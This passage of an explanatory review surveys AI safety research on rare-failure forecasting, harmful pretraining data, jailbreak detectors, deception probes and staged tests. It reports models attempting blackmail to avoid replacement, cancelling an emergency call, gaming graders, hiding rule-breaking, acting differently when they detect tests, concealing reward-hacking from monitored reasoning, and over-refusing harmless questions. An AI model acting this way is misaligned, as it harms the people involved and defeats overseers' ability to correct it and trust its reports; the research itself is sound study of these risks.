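| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) |

A test with 1,000 queries covers the first two rows, and the developer forecasts the other two. The method fits the trend to only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so an unlucky selection can shift the forecast considerably.

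When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes and models in one set of experiments, 72% were that close. The average error in those experiments was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

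Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. Jones and colleagues also varied only the number of queries, by up to about a thousandfold, and not the kind of query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) suggests that the kind of query matters. It estimated how often 12 models would produce extremely resource-consuming answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

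In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI then compared the predictions from these tests with what happened after release. Because the tests look like ordinary use, the model is less likely to recognise them as tests and behave differently.

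Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment.

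Overall, the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed. The simulation beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It is therefore most useful when rates have changed, which is also when an old safety record is least reliable.

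Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is a little under 10%). They suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would still miss dangers that arise from a model's new ability if the old conversations never prompt the model to use it.

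## Language models trained with and without harmful examples

Language models learn about harm mainly from text that people wrote. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which includes insults, threats, crime reports and stories about computers that kill people. A model can therefore learn a lot about harm before anyone uses it, as the delivery robot could if it studied thousands of accident reports before its first trip.

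Researchers can therefore run a direct experiment by removing harmful text from the collection, training a second model on the rest, and comparing the two. The parallel with a fast-learning robot is imperfect, because a filter removes the harmful examples here, whereas the robot sees few failures because it is cautious. Another difference is that a robot is penalized for falling, but pretraining doesn't penalize threats and instead trains the model to predict them. The same example therefore teaches the model both to recognize a threat and to write one. Cosmos Policy had a similar problem when it partly learned to imitate failed grasps.

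It helps to distinguish how often a model produces harmful text, how well it recognises such text, and how easily developers can steer the model away from producing it, because a change in the training data can improve one of these and worsen another.

### What a toxicity filter removes

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the first two abilities. At the time, developers routinely filtered out toxic text but rarely documented the effects. The researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For the toxicity experiments, an automatic classifier gave every document in a collection of web pages a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed the documents above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off removed 39% of the text. In a separate experiment, they removed the 8% of documents with the lowest scores.

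The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxic text. Models trained with the reverse filter were the best at identifying it on every test. Longpre and colleagues had trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before these tests, but this extra training did not make up for what the filter had removed.

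The smaller amount of training text probably doesn't explain the loss in the filtered models. Identification improved when the researchers filtered for writing quality instead, even though that removed up to about half of the text.

The loss was small in at least one comparison. Books contain a lot of profane and sexual language, and leaving them out of another text collection reduced toxic output by about 6%. The score on the hardest of four identification tests fell from 84.1 to 82.6.

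### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added the third ability, steering. (They are a different team from the one behind Safe-CRL.) Their starting point was that a neural network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal activity. They measured this overlap with a quantity called entanglement:

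entanglement of concept i = largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i is the direction that represents concept i, scaled to length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have a dot product of 0.8. If developers shift the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity, they also shift it 8 units away from medicine, and the model's medical answers may get worse.

In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the concepts with the fewest training examples were the most entangled. As the researchers added examples, the entanglement of these concepts fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. This suggests that a scarce danger is hard to control because the model has no separate representation of it that developers could adjust.

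The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained each version twice, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, depending on the version.

The researchers measured how clearly the models represented toxicity using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the many small units that combine information from different parts of a text. The probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average for models trained with 25% forum text than for those trained with none. The number of heads with high accuracy also increased, which was more useful because steering uses only the best heads.

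Li and colleagues steered a model by shifting the activity of its 30 best heads away from toxicity as it generated text. In the table, toxicity is an automatic score from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity of output | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | none | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean text only | weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
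| Clean text only | strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% toxic text | none | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% toxic text | weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% toxic text | medium | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| With 10% toxic text | strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was much less toxic for a similar reduction in general ability. At a loss of about 2.64, its toxicity was 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model. At a loss of about 2.87, it was 8.2, compared with 19.8. The toxicity score of 2.6 in the last row is less attractive because the loss rose by 0.61, which means the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half its previous probability.

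The benefit also depended on the method. When the researchers trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers instead of steering them, toxicity was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one trained with 10% toxic text. When they trained the models on good answers alone, the difference was less than two points.

When toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Adding toxic text also makes the model more toxic when the steering is off, which is a serious drawback if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then switch the steering off.

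### Harmful text with an explanation

Developers may be able to train on rewritten versions of harmful text instead of using it raw or removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm. They scored text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

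| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals of the most harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With essays on why such requests are harmful as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model worse by five percentage points. Maini and colleagues think it had not learned how to respond to harmful requests because it had never encountered any, but the change is small enough that chance differences between training runs might explain part of it. Adding explanations and refusals improved the model by much more.

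These figures come from a test late in training. The researchers first gave all the models ordinary safety training, after which almost none of them answered harmful requests, so a test at that point would have shown hardly any difference between them. The differences appeared after the researchers then trained the models on mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The models may have lost their caution for the same reason as the Pong agent, whose later training no longer contained the danger.

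In the full version of their method, the researchers also inserted a special warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model writes an answer, it considers several possible continuations, and the method discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The model's recognition of harmful text thus steers its answers, and it only has to rank the continuations correctly. After the mathematics training, the model trained with the full version answered 8.4% of harmful requests. When the researchers introduced the marker only after pretraining, the model answered about 30%.

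Models that recognise harm better don't always behave better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and started safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Earlier starts made it easier for probes to separate safe from harmful examples. However, when the models generated answers in the usual way, they often resisted harmful requests best if the interventions had started later, after a first phase of only safe text. Starting at the beginning was best when the researchers also steered the model as it wrote. A clear internal representation of harm therefore seems most useful when the method of generating answers draws on it.

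### Where ignorance works

The case for filtering is strongest for dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that didn't display the possible answers, and their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably decline.

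The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo, even by training them on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. It lasted through more than ten times as much of this training as existing safeguards added after pretraining did. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly weakened one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests. This may explain why their results seem to contradict the experiments with toxic text. A model can put together an insult from words it has learned in harmless contexts, but it is much less likely to guess a precise experimental result that appears in only a few documents. Developers who filter out those documents want the model to fail to generalise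 in this way.

The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of filtering under the same conditions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* study and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harmful purposes, which fits the hypothesis.

Ignorance also fails as a safeguard when someone else supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested the models' knowledge, so it is unclear whether the models could recognise a dangerous biology question. If ignorance of the subject also weakened that ability, a filtered model with a search tool might give a dangerous answer without any sign of caution.

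### Stories about misbehaving AI

The same question arises for stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. The web contains many of them, and a model that learns to predict them might learn to act the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most of the text about AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions, acting badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

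Each model then answered thousands of questions that each offered an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations similar to those in some of the questions, but none for the rest.

| Training data | Harmful choice, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choice, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
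| With documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped far more than filtering did, and they helped just as much on the other questions. The bad examples had little effect, and none outside the situations they described.

A model that chose at random would make the harmful choice 50% of the time. A model that always picked the first option would too, because the researchers averaged over both orders. So the 45% and 51% in the table don't show that these models had a strong tendency to misbehave. They may have had no consistent preference until the documents about good behaviour gave them one.

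Many of those documents also described an AI that considered the harmful action and decided against it, so the model learned about the danger and the right response together. The counterfactual robot failures had a similar advantage because each was paired with a success. The filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with bad examples had been slightly worse than the ordinary model before this training but did better after it. Li and colleagues had observed the same reversal with toxic text. However, when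 Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the increase in harmful choices persisted after the later training.

### Do the results conflict?

The results mostly agree for models that have had no later training or steering. Removing toxic text from the training data reduces toxic output, removing stories about AI reduces harmful choices, and removing dangerous facts reduces dangerous knowledge. If developers planned to release a model in this state, filtering would look like a good choice.

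The results diverge after further training. A model trained on some harmful examples can end up safer than one trained without them, because the examples give it a clearer concept of harm, which later training can use. This has happened with toxic language and with misbehaving AI, but it depended on the method and on when the examples appeared. There is no similar result for dangerous facts, where models trained on filtered data kept their advantage.

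The evidence on recognition is the most relevant to the scarcity hypothesis. Both toxicity studies found that models recognise harm less well when they have fewer examples of it, though the loss was only about one percentage point in the comparisons above. Neither study's main results cover calibration.

The results may also differ for larger models and training sets. The models tested had between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters and were far less capable than today's leading models. Filtering a larger training set also leaves more harmful text behind. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, 1% of them toxic, and a filter that removes 98% of the toxic text. The remaining 3 billion toxic tokens are more than the roughly 2 billion that Li and colleagues added in their 10% version. A large model might still learn the concept of toxicity from what the filter misses if learning depends on the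 number of toxic examples, but might not if it depends on their share of the data. Tice and colleagues list a similar question about fixed amounts of data as open.

### A thousand examples from one attack

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate detector that checks each request. Like a robot's safety critic, this detector is a safety model, and it has the same difficulty with new dangers because there may be only one example of each at first.

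In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how to respond when someone finds a new way to make a model answer harmful requests. For each of six kinds of attack, they took one successful example and had another language model make 1,000 attempts at variations on it. They then trained a detector on the variations and on ordinary, harmless requests, and set its cut-off so that it blocked no more requests than before.

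Averaged over three language models, attacks of the same kinds became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and modified versions that the detector had not encountered became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. Much of this reduction came from the artificial variations. When the researchers trained the detector only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations.

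This is good evidence for the generalisation hypothesis, since one failure of each kind was enough to prevent most similar ones. But the unfamiliar attacks were modified versions of the same six kinds, so the test does not show how the detector would handle a seventh kind. Simpler detectors that searched for patterns in the wording also blocked familiar attacks well, but their accuracy fell much more on the modified ones.

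The language model that wrote the variations had already learned a great deal about how people phrase such requests, which helps explain why one example was enough. As with FailureGen's clips, the extra examples can be only as varied and realistic as that model's training allows.

Peng and colleagues also point out that the first attack has to succeed before anyone can respond to it. This may be acceptable if each failure does little harm and someone notices it soon, but the method comes too late if a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

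### Learning to detect lies from borrowed examples

Deception detectors have even fewer natural examples to learn from, because models rarely lie without encouragement and it can be hard to prove that they did. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) therefore built a collection of 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that contradicts something the model should know. They trained probes to detect these falsehoods from the internal activity of nine language models.

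Most of the examples came from existing datasets. The researchers took conversations in which an assistant had answered truthfully or untruthfully, then added a question about whether the answer was accurate and a reply of yes or no. One conversation can supply both a true and a false reply, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic alone.

Nearly all of this text was off-policy. One of the nine models had written 3% of it, another had written 0.7%, and the other seven had written none. If a model's own statements were mostly false and the off-policy ones mostly true, a probe could learn to recognise who had written a sentence instead of whether it was a lie. To prevent this, the researchers added off-policy text to the parts of the collection that models had written themselves.

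The main test was very different from the training data. AI agents carried out long computer tasks, and in some runs they were also told to pursue a hidden goal that the user had not asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested. They compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

| Test | AUROC of the best probe | AUROC of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions |
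|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (628 tasks) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These seemingly small differences matter more when false alarms have to be rare. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on another large model. The probe also cost far less to run.

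A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high for an event that almost never happens. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, 100 of them sabotage, and the probe catches 80 of those. The probe would also flag about 10,000 harmless steps, or roughly 125 for every sabotage step it catches. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false alarms may be a problem in practice. They also set the cut-offs using the harmless steps in the test, so the false-alarm rate could be different on other data.

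The success of borrowed examples is surprising, given that the robot arm spilled sweets because its safety critic had learned from another policy's actions. One difference may be that only the text is borrowed in this study. The probe reads the activity that the text produces inside the model it will later monitor, while the robot arm's critic had no such link to the policy it monitored.

Variety and quantity probably matter too. The collection contains 28 types of conversation, and detection on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000 examples. The main results don't compare this set with the same number of on-policy examples, so a model's own lies might still work better than text from other sources, if researchers could collect enough of them.

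An earlier 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective for models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues returned to this test, using models that other researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it, along with one of their own. The new probes worked better than the earlier study suggested, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for the worst. A much simpler method, which asked the model whether it was lying and compared the probabilities of it admitting or denying this, did about as well, with a median of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes.

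The researchers' own model recommended a fictional company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe identified these false denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. With users of the free version, the model gave neutral advice and still denied having a hidden goal. The probe flagged only 2% of these denials, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model behaves like a different character with each type of customer, and that the character for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

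They also acknowledge that their training examples are largely artificial and that only 5.5% of them include a model's written reasoning. The agents in the sabotage tests had been told to pursue the hidden goal, so the results may not apply to an agent that develops such a goal by itself. If a harmful tendency appears only in certain situations, a probe may detect nothing until the model is in one of them.

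## Staged catastrophes in the training and testing of language models

A language model's pretraining data can contain thousands of accounts of blackmail and sabotage, but the model gets almost no practice in situations where it could commit either. Such situations are rare in ordinary use, and developers can't let a real one continue just to see what the model does. Some can't occur until a model is more capable or has more access. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions can't blackmail anyone by email, so its conversations reveal little about what it would do with an email account.

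*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4, a family of models Anthropic released in 2025, consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. This training had worked for chatbots, but it did not prepare the models for tests in which they acted on their own. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories.

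Developers therefore build staged scenarios, some for testing and others for training, in which a model could cause serious harm if the situation were real. Rahtz and colleagues similarly suggested that a robot could practise with plastic cups before it carries porcelain. Such practice helps only if the robot handles plastic as it would handle porcelain, and if what it learns carries over to other fragile things. Both conditions are doubtful for language models.

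### Building a dilemma

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers through staged scenarios. The best known was about blackmail, and the researchers built it in five steps:

1. They gave the model a role. It was "Alex", which read all the email of a fictional company and could send messages without approval.
2. They gave it a motive. Emails revealed that the company would replace Alex that afternoon. In most versions, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a global outlook.
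3. They gave it an opportunity. Other emails showed that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.
4. They closed off the harmless alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.
5. They wrote control versions without the motive, in which Alex had no special goal and the emails stated clearly that nobody would replace it.

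Another language model then classified each run, with help from a simple text search. The score is the share of runs, usually out of 100, in which the tested model attempted blackmail.

With both motives present, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. In the control versions of this scenario and of a similar one about leaking secrets, the only harmful act was a single leak. Since the versions differed only in the motive, this is good evidence that the motive caused the behaviour.

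The 96% comes from prompts that Anthropic's researchers had rewritten repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, so it does not estimate how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers also warn that placing the affair right next to the threat may have encouraged the model to use it. Correcting for this selection with importance sampling would require knowing how often a model faces such a dilemma in ordinary use, which nobody knows. Anthropic had seen no case of this behaviour outside tests.

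In the most extreme scenario, which came closer to a catastrophe, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%. The researchers excluded every model that cancelled more than 1% of calls in a control version without a conflict, because such a model had probably misunderstood the situation. They describe the setup as extremely contrived, and the models might well have noticed this.

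### Real or staged?

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it judged the blackmail scenario to be real. The prompt included a notice that the model was either in a test or in real use and should consider which before acting. In 500 runs, the model concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and that it was a test 64.8% of the time. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests.

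The model may behave better when it believes that it is in a test, in which case tests underestimate the danger. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't choose which runs fell into which group. The model might have been more likely to conclude that the situation was real in runs that were already heading towards blackmail, or a chance turn early in the reasoning might have led to both the conclusion and the blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions.

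A better comparison is between runs with and without the notice, because the researchers did control whether it was there. The percentages correspond to about 59 attempts in 107 "real" runs and 21 in 324 "test" runs. Even if the model had attempted blackmail in all 69 remaining runs, the total would be 149 out of 500, or 30%. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's. The notice therefore cut the rate by about two thirds or more.

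This drop is causal evidence, but it doesn't quite isolate the effect of the model believing it is being tested, because the notice may also have reminded the model that someone might be judging its behaviour. Extra deliberation is a less likely explanation, because the original prompt already told the model to deliberate. The notice also affected the runs in which the model settled on "real", since 55.1% is well below 86%.

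### Newer models recognise more tests

Developers have since begun to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. For its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic used tools that translate parts of a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A judge model scores each test conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice it made.

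*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, recognition influenced 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The models may have noticed a test in a larger share of conversations, because noticing that doesn't affect a choice scores at most 5.

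The 43% figure also doesn't measure how the recognition affected behavior. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or go along with one because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The main complaint in the same post is that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

Counting a model's remarks about tests is even less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. In an automated audit, Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes most of this increase to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

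A model that recognises more tests can look safer even if its behaviour in real situations has not changed. Suppose a model does harm in 55% of the scenarios it takes as real and 6.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test scenarios, its measured harm rate is about 31%. If a successor with the same two rates recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to about 9%.

### Changing the belief

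The way to measure this effect is to change only what the model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind in a programming environment that tempts a model to cheat. Half of the prompts had an added line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark for measuring the behaviour of agents.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
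|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, so the two sets of figures concern one model. Together they suggest that it recognises tests more often than its predecessors and reacts to them more strongly. In the same experiment, the difference between the two versions looks much smaller when the model has less information. Without the line, Fable 5.2 still cheated in a third of runs.

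The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. The table covers a single environment, chosen because the model cheats there. On a benchmark of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and the author's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

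It is also unclear which belief the added line changed, because it indicated both that this was a test and that someone was measuring behaviour. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, about how capable the grader is, and about whether partial success earns points. Mentioning a benchmark could change all three. Researchers could separate them with more versions of the prompt. For example, they could tell the model in one version that it is in real use under close supervision, and in another that it is in a test whose results nobody will read.

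Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how Anthropic looks in the model's internal activity for unspoken recognition that it is being tested, then studies the effect of suppressing it. This avoids the extra information that a prompt would add, but concepts can overlap inside the model, as in the experiments with toxic text. If "this is a test" overlaps with "this is wrong", suppressing the first also weakens the second, and the model may behave worse for a reason unrelated to tests. A control that shifts the activity by the same amount in an unrelated direction would reveal general damage, but not this overlap.

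Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a task in which Gemini 3 broke a rule in 80% of runs and concealed it from the user. In some of those runs, the model noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and broke the rule anyway. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of recognition's effect on behaviour, and perhaps its direction, for each model and each kind of scenario.

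### Training close to the test

Developers can use staged scenarios to train models as well as test them, but how well the training works depends on whether the model applies what it learned to situations that look different. In a controlled comparison, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional training on several data sets and measured its average rate of harmful choices across three staged tests, which offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

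Their first data set came from thousands of scenarios built like the tests. They kept about 10,000 runs in which the model had not taken the harmful option and trained it on those. For a second version, they instructed the model to think about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instruction before training. The answers in this version more often explained why the harmful option was wrong.

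The last data set contained no such scenarios. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's document setting out the model's values. The model has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use.

| Additional training | Tokens | Similar to the tests? | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
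| None | none | n/a | 22% |
| Safe choices in staged scenarios | 30 million | yes | 15% |
| Safe choices with better reasons | 30 million | yes | about 3% |
| The same with more examples | 85 million | yes | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | no | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right action barely reduced harmful choices. Examples that showed the same action in the same kind of situation, but with better reasons, reduced them far more. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each data set, so a shortage of examples can't explain the weak result. The robot world model in the tabletop experiment likewise learned more from counterfactual failures than from an equal number of ordinary failures.

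The reasons also mattered in the advice data. In the last step of producing that data, a model rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of about 1%, so giving advice alone was not enough.

Of the two results of about 1% in the table, the one from the model trained on advice is more reassuring. The tests were unfamiliar to that model, so its low rate is evidence of transfer, whereas the model trained on staged scenarios had practised on scenarios similar to the tests.

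### Results on unlike situations

Anthropic's automated assessment covers many kinds of misbehaviour besides the three in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, though it was trained on a small fraction of the data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same weakness. It had trained on staged scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on such scenarios. Those models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

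Other training material unlike the tests also helped:

- *Documents and stories.* The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories aimed at the staged tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had found a comparable benefit from artificial documents about well-behaved AI.
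- *Varied settings.* In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary training conversations, in which a user asks for something harmful, and added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. The tools were useless for the request. Even so, the model's behaviour in the staged tests improved somewhat faster during training.

A separate experiment at Anthropic isolates the effect of reasons more cleanly. Researchers taught two models different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then trained both on identical examples of those preferences. When tested on unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, each model made choices that followed the values it had learned first. Since both models saw the same examples, only the earlier explanations could account for the difference. This supports the idea that an explanation determines how far and in which direction a lesson generalizes,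 though a wrong explanation would presumably generalize just as well.

These results are encouraging for the generalisation hypothesis, with some reservations. Anthropic used its own audit to test its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of zero, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which a model would still take catastrophic action. By the rule of three, a hundred clean runs of one scenario put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate in that scenario, but they cover only one kind of dilemma.

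Part of the improvement could also come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it was not in their pretraining data. But training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could still teach a model to recognize one. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the tests while varying whether the model believes the situation is real, as in the Fable experiment.

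### When the evidence disappears

Training on a staged scenario can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the tests risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect but does not reduce it much elsewhere. An accident at Google provides a clearer measurement.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When they train on programming tasks, they sometimes find shortcuts that satisfy the grader without solving the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. The shortcut often appears in the written reasoning, which makes it easy to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

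The numbers come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

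Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a given number of tasks at the start, and that shortcuts rose to 126, in line with the typical features of the solutions. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A count of the words in the reasoning would suggest that shortcuts had fallen from 100 to 39, less than a third of the actual number.

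Google compared this run with a similar one done after the training process could no longer see the reasoning. In the second run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. This run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

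The accident also matters for safety models. If developers used the reasoning to label examples of shortcuts, they would mislabel 46 of the 126 shortcuts as harmless at the end of training, compared with 11 of 100 at the start. A few wrong labels were enough to ruin the Road Runner classifier. Unlike the Pong agent, which attempted fewer forbidden moves, this model probably took more shortcuts while producing fewer recognisable examples of them.

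### How far the comparison with robots goes

Language models most resemble data-efficient robots during reinforcement learning, when a model gets feedback only on the situations it enters. Claude 4 had practised safe behaviour in conversations but received no correction for what it might do with an email account, just as the delivery robot gets none for the stairs. Excessive caution can persist for the same reason. If a model refuses every request that mentions poison, including a parent's question about which houseplants are toxic, it never produces a good answer for training to reward. Developers can fix this more easily than the robot's engineers can, because they can write the missing answer themselves.

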